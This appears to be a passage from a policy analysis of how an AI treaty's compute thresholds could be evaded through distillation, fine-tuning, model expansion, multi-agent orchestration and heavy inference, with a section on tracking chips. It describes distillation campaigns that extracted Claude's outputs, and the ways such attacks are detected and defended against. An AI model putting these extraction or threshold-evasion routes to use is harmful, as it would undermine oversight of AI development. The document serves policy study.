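| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 |

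These figures don't measure how much training data the companies obtained. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude and sent back its answers, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot kept at least some of them. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. On the other hand, Anthropic can count only the campaigns it detects. It also has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with these companies and is pushing for export controls on chips.

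OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says the company stopped an attempt, first visible in early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published a joint advisory on distillation that names six Chinese companies and calls the practice the core of their strategy. The advisory also argues that DeepSeek's well-known training cost figure of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data.

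The advisory's dates are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5, Grok 4 and several versions of Claude as sources for R1 and for DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on, but R1 came out in January 2025, before any of these. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, but they say the distillation took place between late 2024 and mid-2025, and GPT-5 wasn't released until August 2025. The accusation may still be true, but a treaty body would need better evidence than the advisory gives for R1.

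Analysts also disagree about how much the distilled data helped. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI says he thinks distillation matters mainly for getting a model started on reasoning, and that the samples Anthropic described for reinforcement learning were too few to have much effect. CNAS takes the opposite view, citing Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges in the February report contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. It says each company's share would exceed R1's 6.4 billion tokens of fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude".

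That comparison assumes equal shares. At the same number of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges total 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than R1's fine-tuning data. Lambert's scepticism seems reasonable for an operation of that size. It is harder to apply to the 12.1 million exchanges DeepSeek generated in two weeks of July, and harder still to Alibaba's 151 million. Nobody outside these companies can measure the effect directly, because that would mean training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS estimates that such an experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

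A compute threshold would catch very little of this. If Alibaba had trained a 32-billion-parameter student model on all 151 million exchanges, at 10,000 tokens each, the training would have taken about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP. That exceeds MIRI's post-training limit but is only 3 per cent of the EU's threshold.

The teacher's owner can make copying harder. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes transcripts less useful as training data. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data harvested by 90 to 99 per cent. Even after a 99 per cent cut, a campaign as large as Alibaba's would get about 1.5 million exchanges, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek used to train R1's students. A company cannot use such measures to protect a model whose weights it has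 published.

### When fine-tuning should count

A developer could also train a model to just below a threshold, continue training it on general data, and call the extra training fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos think it would be impractical to prevent this by counting all fine-tuning toward the threshold, for much the same reasons that Heim and Koessler give. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone.

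They would instead count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 per cent of the computation used to train the original model, whether in one run or several added together. The figure comes from the scaling law for Chinchilla, a model from 2022. The loss in those experiments varied by about 1 per cent through chance, so Pistillo and Villalobos look for a fall of 2 per cent before they accept that a model has improved. With an exponent of 0.15, the necessary increase in computation is

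0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4 per cent, which they round up to 15.

Adding runs together is a clear improvement on MIRI's draft, where a developer can split post-training into many small runs. The percentage is less convincing, because it marks the point at which more of the same training makes a model detectably better at predicting text in general, and a model can gain a specific ability with much less computation. In the DeepSeek example, distillation used 0.04 per cent as much computation as the student's pre-training. Pistillo and Villalobos mention a similar exception, a method that greatly improved performance with 0.1 to 1 per cent of the original computation.

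The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set an even higher threshold. A company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes legally responsible as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. A company that becomes a provider this way has duties only for its modification.

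For the 32-billion-parameter student, the EU threshold of a third of the original computation is about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 750 times the computation used in the distillation run. The EU rule is a reasonable way to decide who must do the paperwork, since it spares thousands of small firms that adapt a model for their own use. But it would be a poor way to detect new capabilities, and a treaty shouldn't use it for that.

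California's vetoed 2024 bill set a fixed threshold for fine-tuning of 3 × 10²⁵ operations and a minimum cost of $10 million. A fixed number is easier to apply because a company knows how much computation it has used but may not know how much the original developer used. However, the bill applied this threshold only to models already over its main one, so nobody would have had to count the computation used to fine-tune a smaller model.

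Drafters could avoid choosing a percentage by requiring tests before and after fine-tuning. The original model is available for comparison, so a tester can measure what fine-tuning added. This approach has the usual weaknesses of testing, and it would be too expensive for 80,000 models. But it could work for fine-tuning on data from a much stronger model, where a large gain is most likely.

### Rules for students of stronger models

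Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using an existing model as a teacher can cut the computation needed by a factor of up to about 10. They suggest either giving a student model the same duties as a model over the threshold whenever its teacher is over it, or making the threshold ten times lower for any model that has a teacher. The second option would set the threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP in the EU and 10²⁵ FLOP under the American order, which was still in force when they wrote.

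The factor of 10 is very rough. Some of the evidence concerns the student's size, not the computation used to train it. TinyBERT, for example, is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, but training computation also depends on the amount of data. Where the evidence concerns computation, the savings vary widely. One set of distilled models needed 60 per cent less computation than ordinary training, a factor of 2.5, while another model used 50 times less than its teacher. Other figures come from reinforcement learning agents trained with help from existing agents, and may have little bearing on language models. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments weren't designed to measure such savings.

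A rule based on the teacher's status doesn't need the estimate. It would also cover a company that trains a very large model, never releases it, and sells only a smaller student. But it would cover many weak models, because even a few answers from a large teacher would trigger it. A drafter would need to set a minimum amount of teacher output, such as a number of tokens or a share of the training data.

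New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, covered models produced by "knowledge distillation" from a frontier model if the new model's computation cost more than $5 million. The amended law probably dropped this clause. It follows California's approach, which defines a frontier model by the model's own training computation and doesn't mention distillation.

The clause would not have covered most of the cases that matter. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $5 million buys about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The example student cost about $1,100 to distil, or $2.4 million including its pre-training, so it would have been exempt even if its teacher had been the most capable model in the world. A lower threshold would help, but the legislature would have to keep reducing it because the price of computation keeps falling.

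The AI Act counts the computation used to generate synthetic data. This works reasonably well when a company distils its own model, because it knows how large the teacher is and how many answers it discarded. It works badly when the teacher belongs to somebody else, because the Act's recital doesn't specify whether the student's developer must include operations run on another company's computers, and the developer may not know how many there were. Generation accounted for less than a thousandth of the total in the DeepSeek example. Counting it matters for very large teachers, but won't usually push a small student over a threshold.

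### Enlarging a trained model

In model expansion, a developer copies the parameters of a small trained model into part of a larger network, adds new parameters, and trains the result. The larger model learns faster than one that starts from random parameters because part of it is already trained.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate the saving at 20 to 76 per cent. Suppose a model would take 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train from scratch. With a saving of 50 per cent, a developer could reach the same performance with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and stay below the EU's threshold. The EU's cumulative count would probably include the small model's training, but in one experiment that was only 1 per cent of the total, so including it would change little.

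They propose lowering the EU threshold to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for expanded models, or to 2 × 10²⁴ to allow for the largest savings. These numbers are uncertain. The 76 per cent saving comes from an image-recognition model, and the same method saved 39 per cent on the language model BERT. Most of the experiments used models that are tiny by today's standards, and the savings may not carry over to models thousands of times larger.

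Expansion also probably doesn't need its own rule. Enlarging a model is a more efficient way to train, much like using a better algorithm. Regulators don't set a separate threshold for every new algorithm, and setting one for expansion would give companies a reason to argue about whether their method counted. It seems simpler to include the small model's training in the total and account for the efficiency gain when regulators next lower the general threshold.

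### Who could verify a model's ancestry

A rule that depends on a model's teacher can be enforced only if someone can identify that teacher, and no regulator can reliably do this yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on developers' self-reported figures and have no independent way to check whether a developer has used distillation or fine-tuning to get around a threshold.

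Fine-tuned and expanded models are the easier cases. Fine-tuning usually leaves most parameters close to their original values, so an inspector who has both sets of weights can compare them. If the weights are secret, the inspector would need either the developer's cooperation or the legal power to demand them.

A distilled student model may share no parameters with its teacher, so inspectors have to examine its behavior. For example, some Chinese models output text identifying themselves as Claude. Distillation can cause this because, as Lambert explains, models trained to predict another model's text learn phrases that appear in it often. But a model could also learn the name from conversations posted online, so such output is evidence of distillation but doesn't prove it.

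A watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the teacher's text, would be stronger evidence. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Tom Sander and colleagues detected such a pattern in a student even when only 5 per cent of its training text had come from the watermarked teacher. But the teacher's owner has to add the watermark beforehand, and rewriting the text may weaken it. Governments would also have to trust the company that holds the watermark's key, which might be the one making the accusation.

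The teacher's owner can look for evidence in its records of who used the model. Anthropic linked the February campaigns to particular companies through internet addresses and details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But Anthropic could see only the requests, so it had to infer what MiniMax did with the answers.

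Other companies hold part of the evidence. A customer can use Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services, which promises not to share customers' inputs and outputs with the companies that make the models. CNAS points out that when a campaign is spread over several providers, each sees only part of it. Joint investigations would help, but ordinary customers would lose some privacy.

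Resale makes it harder to trace where a developer's training data came from. Chinese resellers offer access to American models for as much as 70 to 90 per cent below the official price, which Uren notes they can do partly by selling records of their customers' conversations to AI developers. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought such records. A developer who buys a mixed set of data might not know which models produced it. A model trained on another model's outputs can also be used to train a third, so a model could get much of its ability from Claude without its developer ever having used Claude.

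A treaty could require the student's developer, who is best placed to know what went into the model, to record which models supplied data for each training run, how much they supplied, and who sold it. A false record would itself be a breach, and would be easier to prove than the data's effect on the student's abilities. Inspectors approving a run under MIRI's draft could check the record because they see the training data, but nobody would check it for a run of 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

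## Combining permitted models and running them longer

A developer can also make finished models more capable without changing their parameters, by connecting several of them, giving them tools or letting them work on a problem for longer. This involves no training, so a limit on training computation doesn't apply to the resulting system, however capable it is.

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, counts only changes to a model's parameters as training, and its definition of "methods used to create frontier models" excludes anything that leaves a trained model's parameters unchanged, "such as prompting". The draft also bans the development of superintelligence "by any means", which would cover a system assembled from permitted models if it were capable enough. But that ban would be hard to enforce against a company that only connects permitted models. The company hasn't broken the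 training limits, so the draft creates no presumption that it is trying to build superintelligence, and its accusers would have to prove that it is. Since the draft counts a system as superintelligence only if it could destroy humanity, conclusive proof might come too late to be useful.

California's vetoed 2024 bill came closer to covering combined systems. As Pistillo and Villalobos note, it extended to a copy of a covered model "combined with other software". But the model already had to be over the bill's threshold, so the bill would not have covered several smaller models working together.

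### How a composite system works

A composite system is a set of models, tools or agents working together (an agent is a model whose scaffold lets it take actions over many steps). In a typical design, one model acts as the orchestrator, which reads the task and splits it into parts. Each part goes to a worker, which may be a general model, a specialist distilled from a stronger model, or an ordinary tool such as a search engine. A checker tests the workers' output, and a memory stores useful results for later steps.

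*ODSA* (2026) describes a simple version in which the same model plays every role. The orchestrator keeps one running conversation about the problem and never tries to solve it. At each turn it issues instructions, each to a fresh copy of the model that receives only the problem and that instruction. The orchestrator gets the answers back as numbered candidates and can have other copies compare them. A verifier then checks one proposed solution to the problem without access to the discussion that led to it. The process ends when the orchestrator accepts a candidate.

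Other systems combine models from competing companies. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a commercial product whose workers include Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In the stronger version, Fugu-Ultra, the orchestrator writes a plan of up to five steps. For each step it chooses a worker, writes the subtask in plain language, and lists which earlier results that worker may see. The developers restrict what each worker sees because later workers otherwise tend to follow the first one's approach. Workers do share a memory of earlier requests in the conversation, so they don't have to repeat searches. To the customer, the system looks like a single model. Sakana AI needs only paid access to the workers' outputs, not their parameters.

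The orchestrator does need training, which a treaty could count, but it may be a small model. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025), which Fugu-Ultra builds on, describes training a model with 7 billion parameters to direct much stronger ones. The combined system got better results than any of the stronger models did alone. By the usual formula for training compute, a developer could train a model of that size on about 240 billion tokens before reaching 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins under MIRI's draft.

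The draft doesn't specify whether that count includes the workers' operations as part of the orchestrator's training run. The orchestrator's developer has to run the workers repeatedly to learn which plans succeed, and they may use far more computation than the orchestrator. If their operations are excluded, most of the computation could go uncounted.

### The patchwork hypothesis

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear in a network of agents that each fall short of it. They call this patchwork AGI. Their example is a financial report:

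1. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings.
2. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, takes figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
3. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends.
4. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

None of the four agents can do financial analysis alone, but the group can.

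The idea owes much to Eric Drexler, who argued in his 2019 Comprehensive AI Services model that superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from many services with limited tasks than from one all-purpose agent. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind mainly add an account of the safety problems and how to manage them.

They expect a patchwork largely for economic reasons. A top model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough, which creates a market for specialized models. Standard protocols for connecting agents and tools, such as Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, make it easier for one company's agent to use another's. If connecting agents stays expensive, the network will stay sparse and general ability will emerge later, if at all.

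Part of the argument has weakened since December 2025. Tomašev and colleagues pointed out that most models couldn't complete software tasks that took a person more than about three hours, but by May 2026 METR's estimate for one model was about 17 hours. As single models become more general, fewer tasks need a patchwork, though these models can also serve as better parts for one.

A company that builds a composite system on purpose can at least test it. Tomašev and colleagues worry more about a patchwork that nobody designed, in which agents with different owners gradually come to rely on each other, or a new orchestrator suddenly makes much better use of agents that already exist. There might be no clear moment when general intelligence arrived. They suggest watching for several signs:

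- groups of agents routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, across a wide range of subjects;
- the hardest tasks that the best groups can complete keep getting harder;
- new combinations of agents produce new kinds of ability at a faster rate;
- stable groups of agents form that exchange a lot of information with each other.

An inspector could test for the first sign by giving the same tasks to a group and to each of its members. But the result depends on how long the inspector lets each member work alone, because a model that fails once may succeed on its twentieth try. The last sign would require records of communication between many companies' agents, and the companies would be reluctant to share them. The signs are still useful because they concern what a system does, so an inspector can look for them without knowing how its parts were trained.

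### Repeated tries and long chains

Repetition can turn a weak model into a fairly reliable system. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the tries are independent, and a perfect checker recognises a correct answer. The chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model succeeds at a task 10 per cent of the time, a system that runs it 20 times has a 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 per cent chance of at least one success, assuming the tries are independent. This takes about 20 times as much inference compute and no further training.

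Small error rates compound over long tasks. If a task has 20 steps, the model gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, and one mistake ruins the result, the chance of success is about 36 per cent (0.95²⁰). Checking along the way helps a great deal. If the system makes three independent attempts at each step and takes the majority answer, each step succeeds 99.3 per cent of the time and the whole task about 86 per cent.

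*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) takes this approach to an extreme. The task was a 20-disk puzzle that required over a million moves. To have a 50% chance of a perfect run, a system can make no more than about one mistake in 1.5 million moves. The researchers had the model handle one move at a time, collected several answers for each, and chose among them by vote. The system finished without an error, although a few moves needed more than five rounds of voting.

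The puzzle suits this method unusually well because each move is small and has a definite right answer. A research project is harder to divide into such steps, and its early steps often turn out to be wrong for reasons that voting could not have revealed at the time. Still, the result shows that a long chain of steps need not fail just because the model makes occasional mistakes.

### Shared errors and imperfect checkers

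The 88 per cent figure depends on two assumptions that are rarely true. One is that the tries are independent. A model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time on average may have a 20 per cent chance per try on each of half the problems and no chance on the rest. In twenty tries, it would solve about 49 per cent of all the problems. If it always solves one problem in ten and never solves the rest, the extra tries add nothing.

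Real models are somewhere in between. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a result in which voting among one model's answers raised its score on school mathematics problems by 17.9 points, because its attempts went wrong in different places. The gain shrinks as the model's first answers get better.

Different models often make the same mistakes, so combining them can help less than expected. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. A majority vote scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority did not always choose the right answer. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

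The pattern also appears outside law. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates and found that the errors of two models had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures that give less weight to extreme cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. If that continues, combining the best models will add less variety than one would expect from the number of models.

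A method that votes on or selects among models' finished answers cannot score above 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured β for 67 models. In open-ended mathematics and programming, β was above zero, and estimates based on how often pairs of models fail together understated it by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. On multiple-choice questions, β was close to zero, probably in part because at least one of 67 models is likely to pick the right option by luck.

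The ceiling doesn't apply to the financial report, where each agent does a different part and none has to produce the whole answer. Systems that divide a task can therefore do things that voting systems can't, but they need every part to work.

The other assumption is a perfect checker. Suppose the checker accepts every correct answer but also 5 per cent of the wrong ones. Among the answers it accepts from a model that is right 10 per cent of the time, the share that are correct is

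0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.69

If the system returns the first answer that passes, 20 tries give a correct result about 66 per cent of the time, and more tries never raise that above 69 per cent. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that this problem is worse for weaker models, whose wrong programs pass incomplete tests more often. They conclude that no amount of resampling lets a weak model match a sufficiently strong one, and that the best number of tries is often below ten when wrong answers are penalised.

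That conclusion is convincing for the kind of task they studied, but the results of some tasks can be checked very reliably. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, and an attacker trying to get into a network finds out whether an attempt worked. A treaty body therefore shouldn't assume that checking errors will limit a composite system in the areas the body worries about most.

### How much a scaffold adds

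Changing the scaffold around a model can matter as much as using a new model. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent with a standard scaffold and 55.4 per cent with Anthropic's Claude Code. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports these scores and notes that researchers often present gains of 2 to 4 points between models as meaningful progress.

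*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested this under more controlled conditions. The researchers registered their predictions in advance, then ran five models from three companies in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each question. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 28 percentage points. At the harder level, Anthropic's most capable model gained the most from a structured scaffold, although the researchers had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Dividing the work among a planner, an actor and a rater beat a simple loop for Anthropic's models at that level, but not for Google's or OpenAI's.

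Sometimes the choice of scaffold mostly changes how many tokens a model uses. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that a new scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score. An inspector who tests a model against a capability limit in only one scaffold could therefore measure the overall score correctly and still miss a dangerous task that the model can do in another.

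### When more agents help and when they hurt

Adding agents has much less consistent effects. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents that worked separately, agents that debated each other, agents under an orchestrator, and a mixture of the last two. It covered 260 combinations of model, design and test, all with the same tools, instructions and limit on total steps. The table gives the average change in score relative to a single agent.

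| Task | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Workplace tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Software engineering | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

The largest gain was in financial analysis, the same kind of work as in the patchwork example. Several agents could examine different aspects of a company at once, while a single agent had to take them one by one and ran out of steps. In Minecraft, making an object might take three moves, such as looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the item. A team split these moves among several agents, most of which had nothing useful to do, and used up its budget on messages.

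Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to worsen results once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. Teams with an orchestrator contained mistakes better than teams whose members worked separately. On a measure based on the extra work caused by coordination failures, teams with an orchestrator scored 4.4 and teams working separately scored 17.2. The difference in failed tasks was much smaller, with team designs typically having 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's error rate. Two of the six tests used only 20 tasks per combination, so small differences in those tests may be due to chance.

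Many reported successes of multi-agent systems come more from extra computation than from teamwork. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) re-examined nine studies covering 516 multi-agent set-ups, including some from Kim and colleagues. The team beat a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those it no longer did better when the single model could also answer several times and vote. Across all comparisons with single models strengthened in this way, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. Most of the nine studies started from a sceptical position on multi-agent systems, so this average may understate how well such systems perform in general.

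*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for questions that require linking several facts. Given the same reasoning-token budget, a single agent matched or beat five team designs, unless it had trouble using the material it was given.

Discussion can even spread mistakes. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, five copies of a small model that debated for three rounds were unanimously wrong on 16.4 per cent of the questions. Five copies that answered separately were unanimously wrong on 2.4 per cent. According to the paper, communication can help when the agents have different information, when an outside tool checks their work, or when the models make different mistakes. Even then, it can fail. When the evidence was split among five agents, their debate scored 18 per cent, which was below chance, while one copy with all the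 evidence scored 92.5 per cent.

Training an orchestrator can make a combination of models outperform the best single model. *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration* (2026) combined three models with 8 billion parameters each. After the first round of the orchestrator's training, the system scored 67.0 per cent on a programming test, below the best single model's 72.4 per cent. After the fifth round, it scored 88.4 per cent.

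Fugu-Ultra extends this to some of the strongest commercial models. It beat the best of its three named workers on seven of eleven tests, tied on one and lost on three.

| Test | Fugu-Ultra | Best named worker |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 73.7 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 82.1 | 78.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 95.5 | 94.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (many subjects) | 50.0 | 49.8 |
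| MRCRv2 (finding details in long texts) | 93.6 | 94.8 |

Sakana AI sells the product, took most of the worker models' scores from their developers, and didn't give each worker as much computation as the whole system used. In a test of automated AI research, Fugu-Ultra's lead over the best single model was smaller than the variation between runs. The programming gains look more substantial, and the company compares them to a new generation of models. It presents orchestration as a way to "scale performance without scaling training compute", and hopes this will spread frontier AI beyond organisations that can afford the largest training runs, which is what a treaty to keep such abilities scarce would be meant to prevent.

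For a capability threshold, it doesn't matter much whether a gain comes from cooperation or from extra computation. A fair comparison of designs gives each the same budget, but a state that wants more capability can spend more on inference. A rule that counted agents would therefore not cover a single model run a thousand times, but would cover many teams that perform worse than one of their members.

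### Trading training for inference

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues distinguish sequential inference scaling, in which a model reasons for longer before it answers, from parallel scaling, in which it makes many attempts. With both, accuracy tends to rise in proportion to the logarithm of the computation. If going from 1 to 10 units of computation adds five points, going from 10 to 100 adds about five more but takes ten times as much additional computation.

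The idea is older than language models. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that played the board game Go far better than any person, combined a trained network with a search through possible moves. The network was much weaker without the search.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of inference per request can replace about 100 times more training, after which the gains level off. In mathematics and coding, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times more inference can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training. This fits the point about checkers, since both fields have good ones.

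The general estimate implies that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, the most MIRI's draft allows, could match one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, where California's law begins to apply. This estimate is rough. It rests largely on a 2023 Epoch AI analysis that predates reasoning models, and Pistillo and Villalobos warn that the exchange rate between training and inference compute may differ between tasks.

Newer results suggest that the gain depends heavily on the method. In the studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined, voting over several samples added 3.6 percentage points on average. In one study, five votes raised average accuracy from 67.0 to 74.7 per cent. These gains are useful but hardly match a hundredfold increase in training. Reasoning models gain much more from longer inference, but developers had to train them to use it, so part of that gain comes from post-training. In September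 2026, Ansari repeated the figures of 10²⁶ and 10²⁴ to illustrate what may be possible, without a new measurement.

Existing thresholds attach no duty to inference, so computation that a company moves from training to inference isn't counted, whatever the exact rate of exchange between the two. Ansari also notes that often one company trains a model, another runs it, and a user decides how long it works. A legislature that wanted to impose a duty would have to choose which of them should bear it.

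The trade is expensive for anyone with many customers. Assume that developers train with about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP then produces a model with about 91 billion parameters, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP one with about 910 billion. For an answer of 10,000 tokens, the costs at 2 operations per parameter per token are:

- larger model, normal inference: 1.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP;
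- smaller model, 100 times its normal inference: 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP;
- smaller model, 1,000 times its normal inference: 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The smaller model therefore uses 10 to 100 times as much compute per answer. Its developer has saved almost 10²⁶ FLOP in training, so the system uses less compute in total until it has produced between 55 million and 600 million answers. A popular chatbot would reach that number quickly, but a laboratory or an intelligence agency with a few thousand difficult questions never would. Commercial pressure will discourage this workaround in consumer products, but not in the secret projects that worry treaty drafters most.

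### When heavy inference needs a large cluster

The number of chips needed depends on how many answers someone wants and how quickly. The table continues the same example and assumes, as Scher and colleagues do for training, that chips run at half their full 8-bit speed. Chips often run slower than this when generating text because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so the true chip counts are probably higher than those in the table.

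| Answers per day | H100s at 100 times normal inference | H100s at 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 21 | 210 |
| 100,000 | 210 | 2,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,100 | 21,000 |

Giving a million people one such answer a day could take a data centre with 21,000 H100s, which inspectors would probably find. The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft lets anyone keep undeclared could produce between about 750 and 7,500 answers a day. That could be plenty for a research group, though far too few to run an economy.

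The draft's memory threshold doesn't prevent this. The draft also requires monitoring of any set of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek's R1 takes up about 671 gigabytes, just over half the threshold.

Inspectors could also find a large cluster without finding a violation. The draft treaty lets people keep using existing models, and monitoring starts by establishing whether chips are being used for training or inference. If inspectors confirm that 21,000 chips are only running permitted models, the owner is complying, even if those models form a system more capable than anything the treaty would let someone train.

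Inference is also easier to distribute than training. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas separate attempts at a problem can run in different places and send back only text. The draft's definition of a cluster includes chips "networked to perform workloads together", so a system spread over many small sites could still legally be a covered cluster. But an inspector would have little evidence of this, because the traffic between the sites might look like ordinary internet use. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) similarly predicts that distributed computing will make limits on inference less effective than limits on pre-training have been.

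Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, expects rapid growth in inference to reduce the need for power-hungry data centres and derail governance based on training thresholds. But he thinks it would also help a treaty by making the publication of model weights matter less. If a model needs a great deal of inference to reach its full ability, few of the people who download it can afford to run it that way.

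That protection could gradually disappear if developers use the extra inference to train models. Ord describes a cycle in which a developer runs a model for a long time to get better answers than usual, trains a model to produce those answers quickly, then repeats the process with the improved model. Each round of this training, called distillation, changes the parameters, so it would count under MIRI's draft, but it can use less than 10²² FLOP. Most of the computation would go into producing the answers, and the draft doesn't clearly count that.

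## Finding the chips and seeing what they do

Monitoring under a treaty like MIRI's has four steps. Governments track new AI chips as they leave the factory, find existing chips, bring them into declared sites, and check what they are doing there. Inspectors can only check chips they know about, so a gap in any of the first three steps weakens the last one.

### Tracking new chips

Very few companies can make an advanced AI chip. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC has around 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and probably only two or three factories support the process used to make most AI chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, count three producers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

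The draft treaty would put monitors at these factories and follow each chip through testing, packaging and sale to its installation at a declared site. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to each other but not to outsiders. Sales of chip-making machines would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a country could join, build up its own chip industry and then leave. A separate arrangement might bind Taiwan, which already accepts nuclear inspections under one without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

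Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work for now, because nobody could build a secret factory for leading AI chips and governments could stop production if tracking failed. But they analyze only technical feasibility, not how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. China has its own emerging chip industry and would have to let foreign monitors into factories that it probably regards as strategic.

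### Finding the chips that already exist

Monitoring factories doesn't cover chips that companies have already sold. Epoch AI puts the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent of the total. Ownership is therefore fairly concentrated and much better documented than location.

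Of the other 4.5 million chips, Epoch AI attributes 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Governments would do better than Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites and used public sources. They could demand sales records, interview the technicians who build data centres, and use their intelligence agencies.

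The difficulty depends mostly on how many chips are in one place. The table gives the draft's estimates, its expected completion dates for registering clusters of each size, and the time a cluster would need to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| H100s in one place | How easy to find | Registered by | Time to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | Day 1 | 2.8 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
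| 1,000 | Unclear | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Quite difficult below this size | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Difficult | Year 2 | 2 years |

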